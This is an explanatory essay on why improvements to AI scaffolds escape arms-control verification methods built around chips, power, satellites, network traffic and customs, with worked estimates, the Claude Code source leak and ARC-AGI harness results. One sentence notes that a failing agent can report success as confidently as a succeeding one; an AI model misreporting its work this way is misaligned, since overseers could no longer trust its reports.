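# Why software built around AI models leaves no physical trace for arms-control inspectors, and what they could check instead

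## What a scaffold is and what treaty inspectors can observe

A scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around an AI model that lets people use it for a task. It gives the model instructions, connects it to tools such as a browser or a database, keeps a record of earlier steps and controls when the work stops. Programmers can often make an AI system more capable by improving the scaffold without changing the model. This makes international agreements on AI harder to verify, because the methods researchers have proposed mostly look for the specialized chips, buildings and electricity needed to train a large model, and a team can write a better scaffold without new chips or buildings.

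### One agent, one bug

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scaffold built at Princeton University for repairing faults in Python packages. In one example, the fault was in a 3,093-line file that an equation-solving package uses to sort equations into types. One branch of the code put certain high-degree equations into a single type without checking that every power was the same.

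The repair runs as a loop. SWE-agent first sends the model instructions, documentation for a set of commands, a demonstration of their use and a description of the fault. The model returns a short passage of reasoning and one command, and SWE-agent executes the command and sends back the result. A search command returns at most 50 matches; if there are more, it instead returns a suggestion to search more narrowly. The command that opens a file shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time and a count of the lines above and below. In the equation example, the model then produced a note that the code needed a check on the powers and a command to replace lines 404 to 407. SWE-agent checks each edit with a linter, a program that detects malformed code. If the linter finds an error that makes the edit invalid, SWE-agent discards the edit and asks for another attempt. Because a model can take in only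 so much text at once, SWE-agent shortens all but the last five results to a single line each.

A model is a trained network stored as a file of numbers, its weights, and in this repair it only turns one text into another. Using a trained model this way is called inference, while training is the computation that produces the weights. The scaffold is everything else that shaped the repair: the instructions, the 50-match limit, the 100-line window, the linter, the rule about the last five results, and the loop. An agent is the model and scaffold together, with the scaffold running the model in a loop so that it takes many steps toward a goal. The files and programs the agent acts on are part of neither the model nor the scaffold. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, calls them the environment and places the harness between them and the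 model.

Definitions of "scaffold" vary. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats "scaffold" and "agent harness" as synonyms. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model. The distinction would matter little to an inspector, because both consist of text and code outside the model's weights.

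### What an improvement changes

A programmer who wants this agent to repair more bugs can start by changing the prompt, the text sent to the model. When Yang and colleagues removed the demonstration from their agent's prompt, the share of bugs it repaired in a 300-task test fell from 18.0% to 16.3%. The programmer can also add a tool. Tool integration, which lets a model use outside software, requires code that performs the operation and a few sentences of instructions for the model on how to request it. But a tool can make the agent worse. With a search command that displayed matches one at a time, the agent repaired 12.0% of the bugs, against 15.7% with no special search command, because the model tended to page through every match until it used up its budget.

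Rewriting the orchestration is a larger job. Orchestration is the scaffold code that divides a task among several model calls or agents and combines their results. iCAT-agent, the scaffold in *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026), coordinates several agents that each keep a separate context, and its developers ran it with four different models. A programmer reorganizes such a system by changing which agent receives which text, and in what order.

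All of these edits change text files, not the model's weights, and the programmer need not even possess the weights. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind the figures above, while the Princeton team sent it text over the internet and paid for each use. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) instead kept two existing scaffolds and fine-tuned the model, that is, trained it further, on runs in which an agent had succeeded. This method produces new weights and requires a training computation, which is at least the kind of event that an agreement could count.

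An experimenter can vary the model and the scaffold separately. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) tested seven scaffolds and five models on the same six operations in the same code repository. It checked the repository itself to see whether the work was done, because an agent that fails can report success as confidently as one that succeeds. The choice of scaffold can matter a good deal. In *Active-SWE* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 21.0% of a set of bugs inside Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, 11.0% inside SWE-agent and 12.0% inside its smaller relative mini-swe-agent. This result covers one model on a subset of one test, so it is weak evidence for the size of the gap on other work. It still supports Liu's view that capability belongs to the model and scaffold as a pair, and that testing the model alone is not enough to judge an agent in use.

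### Verification, and the satellites of 1972

Harack, Trager and colleagues define verification broadly in *Verification for International AI Governance*, as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess one another's compliance. The prover is the state that claims to comply, and the verifier is the other state or international body that judges the claim. Under some agreements every state has both roles. Some kinds of verification, such as site visits by inspectors, need the prover's help. Others do not, including a state's own ways of watching another state without its permission, which are traditionally called national technical means.

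The term dates from the arms agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the two sides deliberately left it undefined to protect intelligence methods and to avoid offending the Soviets, who were sensitive about sovereignty. In practice it meant mainly satellites, as The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* recounts.

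Satellites could check an agreement only if it limited things they could photograph. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) allowed each side to deploy no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptor missiles around its capital, with radars inside at most six circular sites, each no more than three kilometers across. Launchers and radars are large, stand outdoors and take a long time to build. American analysts already trusted their photographs enough to treat a site's absence from them as evidence that it didn't exist. In a 1968 intelligence report, they concluded that the Soviet Union had established no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because satellites would have photographed any that existed.

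That inference holds only if the forbidden thing unavoidably leaves a physical signature, something measurable from outside such as a shape, heat, power draw or shipments, and if nothing else leaves the same one. In 1969 American officials considered a ban on testing missiles that release several warheads. Reconnaissance satellites also released objects, the capsules that carried their film back to Earth. Colonel Lew Allen, writing for the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, examined weight, propulsion, drag, and the time and place of release, and concluded that none of them distinguished a film capsule from a warhead clearly enough for a verifiable ban.

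The treaty also forbade deliberate concealment that would impede the other side's national technical means, and its companion, the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, contains the same clause (reproduced in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The clause did not require either side to change its current construction or assembly practices, so a factory that already assembled missiles indoors could presumably continue to do so. Programmers already work indoors, so a scaffold team could comply with such a clause without changing how it works, and a satellite would still have nothing to photograph.

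### Ten ways to check an AI agreement

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies this tradition to AI. It examines how a state could detect unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training that another state is trying to hide. A training run might be unauthorized because, for example, it exceeds an agreed number of FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations engineers count to measure a run's size. The paper's ten methods fall into groups according to whose cooperation each one needs.

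| Group | Method | What a verifier would look at |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Remote sensing | Buildings, cooling units and heat, in satellite and aerial images |
| National technical means | Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders about undeclared sites or work |
| National technical means | Energy monitoring | Power use that suggests a large cluster of chips |
| National technical means | Customs data analysis | Shipments of chips, equipment and raw materials |
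| National technical means | Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases of AI hardware |
| Access-dependent | Data center inspections | Chip identifiers, activity logs, total computing power |
| Access-dependent | Semiconductor factory inspections | The number and type of chips a plant can make |
| Access-dependent | AI developer inspections | Code, documents, training records, interviews with staff |
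| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking | The whereabouts of each advanced chip |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip-based reporting | Automatic notices from chips in forbidden use |

Wasil and colleagues use "national technical means" more broadly than diplomats did in 1972. They apply the term to anything a state can do without the suspected state's approval, including gathering information from whistleblowers and bank records as well as satellites. Access-dependent methods require the suspected state to admit inspectors. Hardware-dependent methods require rules about how manufacturers design the chips.

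Eight of the ten methods start from hardware: where it is, who bought it, how much power it draws, and what it is doing. The other two, whistleblowers and developer inspections, start from people and documents and could most plausibly uncover a scaffold. But Wasil and colleagues name ways to evade even these that would suit a scaffold team. A violator could keep the organization small, conceal the code, or do the work in an organization that never registered as an AI developer. Data center inspections might also reveal something about software if chips kept logs of the code they ran. But the search command and the linter in the equation example run on an ordinary computer, and the data center's chips run only the model. Wasil and colleagues concede that methods requiring no access are "limited in their ability to identify software-level violations".

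### Why chips became the target

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and computing hardware. Harack and colleagues regard the hardware as the easiest to control because it is a physical asset. A chip is in one place at a time, and an inspector can count it and read its identifier. Few companies can make advanced chips. Wasil and colleagues note that nobody can produce the latest generation without lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML, so an inspector who knows how many of these machines a factory has, if any, can estimate what kind of chips it makes and the maximum number it could produce.

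A finite stock of chips also eases an old problem in verification, which is that a state can hardly prove it has no teams beyond those it shows inspectors. If inspectors can account for most of a state's chips, the rest set a rough limit on the secret computing it could do. The limit is only rough because the state might also make chips in secret.

Inspectors have no similar way to track data and algorithms. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult for a state to show credibly that nobody has copied a given set of data. They think an agreement governing algorithms would have to control personnel, and it would involve information that states and companies may guard closely. Scaffolds present the same difficulty because they consist of code and prose, which one person can copy in seconds.

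Monitoring chips still has some value, because models run on them as well as train on them. Harack and colleagues expect control of hardware to remain relevant however AI methods evolve. Scaffold developers must also run their agent repeatedly to learn whether an edit helped. Yang and colleagues capped each repair attempt at $4 of inference, so one pass over their 300-task test could cost up to about $1,200. That takes real computing, but it costs far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that Harack and colleagues give for creating the largest models. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Harack and colleagues settle how an agreement should treat this computing. Wasil and colleagues leave unauthorized deployment and inference to future work. Harack and colleagues discuss rules for inference, but describe the verification of agents and of systems that use external tools as underexplored.

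How much this matters for arms control depends on whether scaffold work really lacks a physical signature or leaves one that inspectors have not yet learned to detect, perhaps in the inference compute used for testing. It also depends on what a verifier could check instead if there is no signature.

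## A frontier training run and a scaffold project compared from outside

In March 2025 Colossus, a cluster of chips that Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee, had the highest power demand of any AI supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that demand at 300 megawatts (MW), equal to that of 250,000 American households. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives Colossus's capacity as 200,000 chips. In November 2026 the New Carlisle site of Amazon and Anthropic ranked first in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, with an estimated 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. Epoch AI usually adds a fifth for cooling and power losses at Amazon sites, which would bring New Carlisle to about 1,240 MW, four times what Colossus needed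 in March 2025.

Suppose that ten engineers spend three months improving a scaffold. They use an existing model, write code at ordinary desks, and test each change by running the agent on a set of tasks. A verifier in another state suspects that both the cluster and the project violate an agreement, but it cannot enter either building. It can look for evidence in the electricity grid, satellite images, network traffic, and the chip trade.

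Epoch AI notes that a data center can divide its chips among many jobs and users. So even for the cluster, an outside verifier can use this evidence to estimate the most computing the site could do, but has to guess how much of it went into one training run.

### Electricity

Wasil and colleagues describe learning how much power a site uses by obtaining the grid's data through espionage or by placing measuring devices on the grid. The verifier then uses the energy consumed to estimate how many FLOP the site could have performed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* rates the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of measure, at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, 200,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Chips rarely run at full speed, however. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use 40%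 of full speed as an example for training, which would reduce the total to 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying AI agreements. Four of them set a ceiling for a single training run, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A site like Colossus could exceed any of these ceilings in three months, and a verifier could work this out from a power reading.

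Nearly all of the scaffold project's electricity goes into testing. Suppose the engineers run their agent 100,000 times in the three months, which is about 333 passes over a 300-task test like the one Yang and colleagues used, or nearly four a day. Suppose also that the model processes one million tokens (words or fragments of words) in each run.

The energy needed for one token depends mainly on how fast a chip works through the text, and this varies with the model and with how many requests the chip handles at once. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt (kW), counting its share of the server and the cooling, and processes 460 tokens a second uses about 0.6 milliwatt-hours (mWh) per token. The calculation is then:

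- 100,000 runs × 1 million tokens = 100 billion tokens
- 100 billion tokens × 0.6 mWh = 60 megawatt-hours (MWh)
- 60 MWh ÷ 2,160 hours = 28 kW on average

Colossus would use 60 MWh in 12 minutes. About 23 American households together use an average of 28 kW, and Colossus needs nearly 11,000 times as much.

The speed of 460 tokens a second is an assumption, so it matters how much the result would change if the chips were slower.

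| Energy per token | Speed of a 1 kW chip | Energy in three months | Average load | Time in which Colossus would use as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 mWh | 460 tokens a second | 60 MWh | 28 kW | 12 minutes |
| 6 mWh | 46 tokens a second | 600 MWh | 280 kW | 2 hours |
| 216 mWh | 1.3 tokens a second | 21,600 MWh | 10 MW | 3 days |

If each token took ten times as much energy, the project would still need only about 1/1,100 as much power as Colossus. The last row gives the energy per token at which the project would average 10 MW, roughly the size at which data centers become reliably recognizable in satellite images. At that energy per token, each chip would process little more than one token a second.

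The servers that carry out the agent's commands hardly change this. If each run kept an ordinary server busy for an hour at 100 watts, the servers would add 10 MWh. Software that searches for better scaffolds on its own would make many more runs than ten people would, but at 0.6 mWh a token, it would need 36 million runs of this size in three months to average 10 MW.

Even a verifier who knew the project's exact electricity use would have trouble interpreting it. An average of 28 kW corresponds to 28 chips, which could perform at most about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in three months. The strictest agreement in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. The same energy could therefore power permitted inference or a forbidden round of further training.

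In practice the verifier would not get a separate reading, because the engineers have no reason to run the model in their own building and can rent it from a company that serves thousands of customers from the same data center. At a 300 MW site, the project's 28 kW is about one hundredth of one percent of the load, and a meter at the substation measures only the total. The operator also mixes requests from many customers on the same chips, so no machine belongs to the project.

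Closer measurements would help only to a limited extent. Scher and Thiergart discuss software that estimates what chips are doing from their power draw and data flow. They are fairly optimistic that it could work if inspectors could temporarily see some of the code, but they expect the measurements to look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. A scaffold test is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the engineers' agent can ask the model to repair a bug in exactly the words a paying customer's agent would use. The difference is in what the engineers do with the result, which could at most show up in the model provider's own logs.

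Even the name of the customer is often secret. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, after a complete analysis of the site. The owner and user can also differ. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, as the owner of the original Colossus cluster and Anthropic as its user.

### Heat and buildings

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat that has to leave the building, so large AI data centers are easy to recognize from above. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation that connects the site to the grid. Other large buildings, such as warehouses, may have one of these but seldom all three.

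At Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists identified three substations, cooling towers with large round fans, rows of smaller air-cooled chillers, and gas turbines with cylindrical exhaust stacks. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one substation. Another looked about the same size, so the analysts inferred that it could supply about as much, which the utility's later announcements broadly confirmed. They also estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, but the resulting range of 200 to 500 MW, though it includes the expected 300 MW, is too wide to check a precise limit.

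Aerial and satellite photographs have already helped to enforce a rule at this site, in much the same way as missile launchers were counted in the 1970s. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12, within the 15 it may now keep.

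Images can also contradict a builder's claims. In April 2025 the company building the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the announcement was premature, though it says the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

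The scaffold project has no comparable outward signs. Ten people with laptops fit in any office with ordinary rooftop air conditioning. A sharp enough image might show their cars, but the Federation of American Scientists considers parked vehicles a poor sign of activity even at a known data center, since they show only that staff are probably on site. Each month of work at Ajman left something new on the ground, whereas the office looks the same after three months whether the work has succeeded or failed.

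### The smallest data center that remote methods can find

The engineers might prefer to use their own chips for secrecy, and at the assumed speed they would need the equivalent of 28 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the outward signs of a data center fade as it shrinks.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else such equipment is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Mostly on much larger buildings |
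| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small air-conditioning condensers | 43% of US commercial buildings have units of this kind |

The equipment in the first row gives a site away because it is out of proportion to the building. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a whole array of towers next to such a small building looks odd. An installation with 100 H100s fits into a 12-meter shipping container and has no such telltale equipment. The 28 chips of the scaffold project would need about a quarter of that container. At ten times the energy per token, the team would need 280 chips, which would fit into three containers.

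The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to classify data centers. The program recognized every data center in its sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a single open study can show that detection works at a certain size, but not that it fails at smaller sizes. Intelligence agencies may well do better with methods they don't publish.

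Recognizing a data center in a satellite image is easier than finding one in the first place. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that public satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports, company announcements or its own earlier research, then turns to images. It concentrates on sites of roughly 100 MW and more, and estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with an uncertainty range of 30% to 78%. Some large sites are also hard to interpret in images. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

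Electricity records alone can't identify a data center either. A constant 10 MW load stands out in a utility's records, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines stand out too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW. At 100 kW, the possible sites also include millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone, including any that run refrigerators all night. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining power records with images, since a building that looks normal might still draw an abnormal amount of power.

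All of this assumes nobody is hiding anything. Wasil and colleagues mention putting a data center underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water. A state could also generate the site's power off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out actively concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

A state could also divide a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, or 100,000 chips in total, enough for a large run. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to reveal a secret site. They think a state that wanted to break an agreement would split the run even if that made it 30% more expensive.

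So a determined state might hide a training run from satellites too, and the contrast with the scaffold project is less stark than the Colossus example alone would suggest. But the state would have to work to conceal the run and would still need the 100,000 chips, while the scaffold team doesn't have to do anything to stay hidden.

### Network traffic

Training a large model spreads one computation over thousands of chips. Each chip works out corrections to the model's weights from its own share of the data, and the chips must repeatedly combine these corrections. This produces heavy, distinctive traffic, but it stays on the cluster's internal network. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, traffic through the outside connection is modest and irregular, consisting of downloads of training data, software updates and saved copies of the model. An operator could send even this through ordinary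 connections, or cut the training network off from the internet. Network traffic is the one channel on which Colossus, like a scaffold project, would be hard to recognize from outside.

Dividing a run among distant sites would change this somewhat, because the corrections would have to travel between them. Researchers are working on training methods that exchange corrections less often. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that there is enough room for a model's text but too little for the corrections.

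The scaffold project would easily stay under such a limit because it sends only text. If a token takes about four bytes, 100 billion tokens come to 400 gigabytes. Over three months, that averages 0.4 megabits a second, less than a single video call uses. An observer on the line could measure the volume and timing of an encrypted connection between an office and a company that sells access to AI models, but any firm whose programmers use an AI assistant has such a connection.

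The agent's tools would add some traffic when they download code and software packages. If the team rents servers for the scaffold in the same data center as the model, the text they exchange stays inside the building, and the outside line carries little more than the engineers' typing. Taps inside the data center would catch more of this traffic, but installing them requires the other state's consent.

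### Chips, customs and payments

Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for data centers, partly because so few companies can make the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. They report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips whose owners are unknown to outsiders. That would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest secret cluster.

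Anyone who builds another Colossus has to buy 200,000 of these chips, about 1% of the world's stock. Wasil and colleagues propose that customs officials look for surges in imports that declared data centers can't explain. They point to the American Blue Lantern program, in which officials check arms exports before granting a license, before shipment and after delivery.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so suppliers' public statements and private records could help reveal a hidden site. The spending is also hard to overlook. Epoch AI estimates that data centers typically cost $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so a 300 MW site would cost about $9 billion. A state can still use older chips, make its own, or buy through shell companies, but at this scale it would have to do so thousands of times without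 a mistake.

The ten engineers need salaries, laptops and access to a model. At Yang and colleagues' cap of $4 per attempt, 100,000 runs would cost at most $400,000. A bank may well record this payment, but it would look like a software company paying for an online service, and Wasil and colleagues propose that banks look for hardware purchases.

Under a strict agreement, buying 28 chips would be riskier for the team than renting them. Koopmanschap and Barten list one proposal, published by Scher and colleagues in 2025, under which monitoring begins at 16 H100s. The team would then have to declare its machines or hide them. They also note that diverting chips, for example during transport, is easier when the buyer needs only a few. Renting avoids the problem because the chips sit in a data center that inspectors already know about and approve of.

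The finished scaffold can also change hands without passing through customs. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, which it distributes through npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies that want to keep their code private usually publish it there in scrambled form, but version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a file that lets readers recover the original code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file and announced it on X on March 31. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to March 30.

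The file led to nearly 2,000 source files with more than 512,000 lines of code (The Hacker News, 2026). They included the agent's architecture, its tool integrations and the logic for carrying out its steps (SiliconANGLE, 2026), so they contained much of what distinguishes Claude Code from the bare model. InfoQ reported that within hours people had saved the complete code in several places on the code-sharing site GitHub. Users had made more than 40,000 copies there by the time Anthropic had the code removed, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

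Anthropic confirmed the leak to VentureBeat and called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, and it withdrew the version.

This transfer involved no goods to declare at customs and no payment, since the download was free. The source map was about 60 megabytes (NDTV, 2026), which takes about five seconds to download at 100 megabits a second. Someone watching the network would have seen programmers downloading a package from npm, which is routine.

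This transfer became known because the file was public and Shou announced his find. A state that passes its scaffold privately to an ally, or steals someone else's, has no reason to publish the file or announce the transfer. Anyone who copied the file still needed access to a capable model to run the agent. That requirement would hardly hinder a state that already has such a model, and copying would save it most of the three months of work done by the ten engineers.

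Deleting the code afterwards does not undo the transfer, as SiliconANGLE noted about the leak. When one side dismantled a launcher under the missile treaties, the other side's satellites could confirm that it was gone. If the ten engineers deleted their scaffold in front of an inspector, the inspector could not learn from satellites, customs or banks whether another copy existed.

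## How much a scaffold can add: GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A hidden scaffold matters to an arms-control agreement only if it makes the model inside it much more capable. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of AI reasoning, published a rare controlled measurement of this effect in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, on the same games with two scaffolds. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard scaffold and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

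### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small computer games that come without instructions. The foundation's paper on the test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a screen of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. A player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to find out by trial what each action does and how to win. The game waits for every move, so quick reflexes don't help. Each game has several levels, and later levels build on what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

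The score depends on how few moves the player needs:

level score = (human moves ÷ agent's moves)²

The human figure is roughly the median number of moves among testers who finished the level. An agent that takes 100 moves when the human figure is 10 gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, for that level, and an agent that doesn't finish gets 0%. Later levels count for more, and the total is the average over all the games. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%.

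### What the Provider Adapter does differently

Before each move, a model like Astra writes private reasoning that its users don't see, then replies. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface. It shows the model the game and carries forward the notes the model put in its replies, but not the private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI designed for its own models. One preserves the private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. The other, which OpenAI calls compaction, replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary when the conversation grows too long.

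OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already examined why this matters. The company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% with the official harness, although it had finished much longer commercial games elsewhere. Staff who examined its attempts found that Sol had to work out the game afresh on every move, because it could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to delete the oldest moves. When the staff turned on the two features, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. To let the model keep its reasoning, a programmer only has to send the identifier of the previous response.

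ARC Prize tested Astra on a different, unpublished set of 55 games. It ran the test at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $100) | Adapter cost (nearest $100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
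| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

At every setting, Astra scored higher and cost less to run with the adapter than with the Standard harness. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, pointed out that Astra with the adapter and no reasoning effort beat its own best Standard score by 34 points. On the games that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. If electricity use is proportional to token use, the stronger system needed about half the electricity on those games. A verifier who looked for increased computing as a sign of added capability would have missed this improvement.

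ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's model faces the same interface. The adapter score measures how well Astra plays with the memory features its maker built for it. The foundation now publishes both scores, with labels. Many news reports missed the distinction and compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. TNW admitted doing the same and gave the proper comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

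François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, had made a related distinction in July, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can switch on, provided the tester reports them along with the cost.

### Why the 37 points do not transfer

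The 37-point gap partly measures how much worse Astra plays without features its ordinary users have. Remembering what happened many moves ago helps a player in ARC-AGI-3, and the Standard harness removes much of the memory that OpenAI trains its models to use. OpenAI has both features switched on in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. Neither feature would have any effect on a task that consists of one question and one answer, so the gap doesn't show that a good scaffold adds 37 points on every task.

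The scoring rule also widens the gap because it squares the ratio of moves. An agent that finished every level with 26% more moves than the human baseline would score about 63%, so a modest difference in play can produce a large difference in score. Astra may instead have failed some levels outright, and the total alone doesn't distinguish the two. The score is capped at 100%, so it can't register any improvement beyond that.

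A harness that helps in one game may not help in another. Before the release, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tried them on the other public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with one of these, called the Duke harness. The harness raised the model's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the score was 0.0% with or without it. All of these games have fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize itself considers such games a poor likeness of open-ended real-world work.

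### Johan Land's 29 attempts

Independent researchers can also build scaffolds with large effects. Johan Land built one over several months in the fall of 2025 and describes it in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, consists of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid, with two guesses allowed. On February 3, 2026, ARC Prize announced that Land's system had solved 72.9% of the benchmark's unpublished puzzles, the highest verified score at the time, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2, the OpenAI model that the system relied on most, solved 52.9% by itself at $1.90 per puzzle.

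The system calls three models, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and collects up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. In 8 attempts the model reads the grids as text, in 10 it receives them as an image, and in 11 it writes a program that performs the transformation. If the early attempts agree, the system stops to save money. Otherwise it joins all the attempts, with their full reasoning, into one prompt and gives it to GPT-5.2 three times in parallel. Each run picks the two answers it rates most likely. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two grids with the most points become the final guesses.

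Land uses judges because the most common answer is often wrong on the hardest puzzles. On one puzzle, 12 attempts gave the same wrong grid, 8 gave another wrong grid, and the judges picked the single attempt that was right. But on the public puzzles, the judges solved only 7 more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have, so most of the gain probably comes from the number and variety of the attempts.

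None of this involved training. Land directed the design himself and wrote the prompts and code with the help of AI tools. Other researchers now leave much of the search for better scaffolds to software. The official test on 120 puzzles cost about $4,700, or about $39 per puzzle. Land's 20-point gain came from extra inference, which made each puzzle cost about 20 times as much as with GPT-5.2 alone. He blames part of that on failed calls to OpenAI's service, since a run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 each, still ten times as much as the model alone.

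Land tuned the system on public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%. It scored 72.9% on puzzles he had never seen, and such a small drop makes it unlikely that he merely fitted the scaffold to the answers. The method depends on the model being able to make many independent attempts at a puzzle without risk and compare them before committing to one. An agent can't send an email or shut down a server 29 times and keep the best result.

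A competing system on the same test suggests that there is no settled way to build a scaffold. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these puzzles, reports that the developer Poetiq reached 54% at $30 per puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. According to the survey, this kind of revision accounted for much of the progress in 2025. Land, however, found that revision made his results worse because the attempts became more alike.

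### Compute-equivalent gain

Twenty points on one test and 37 on another are hard to compare, and neither number tells an arms-control negotiator what a scaffold is worth next to a bigger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the amount of extra training compute that would have had the same effect:

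compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to perform as well as the enhanced one. If a scaffold makes a model as good as one trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

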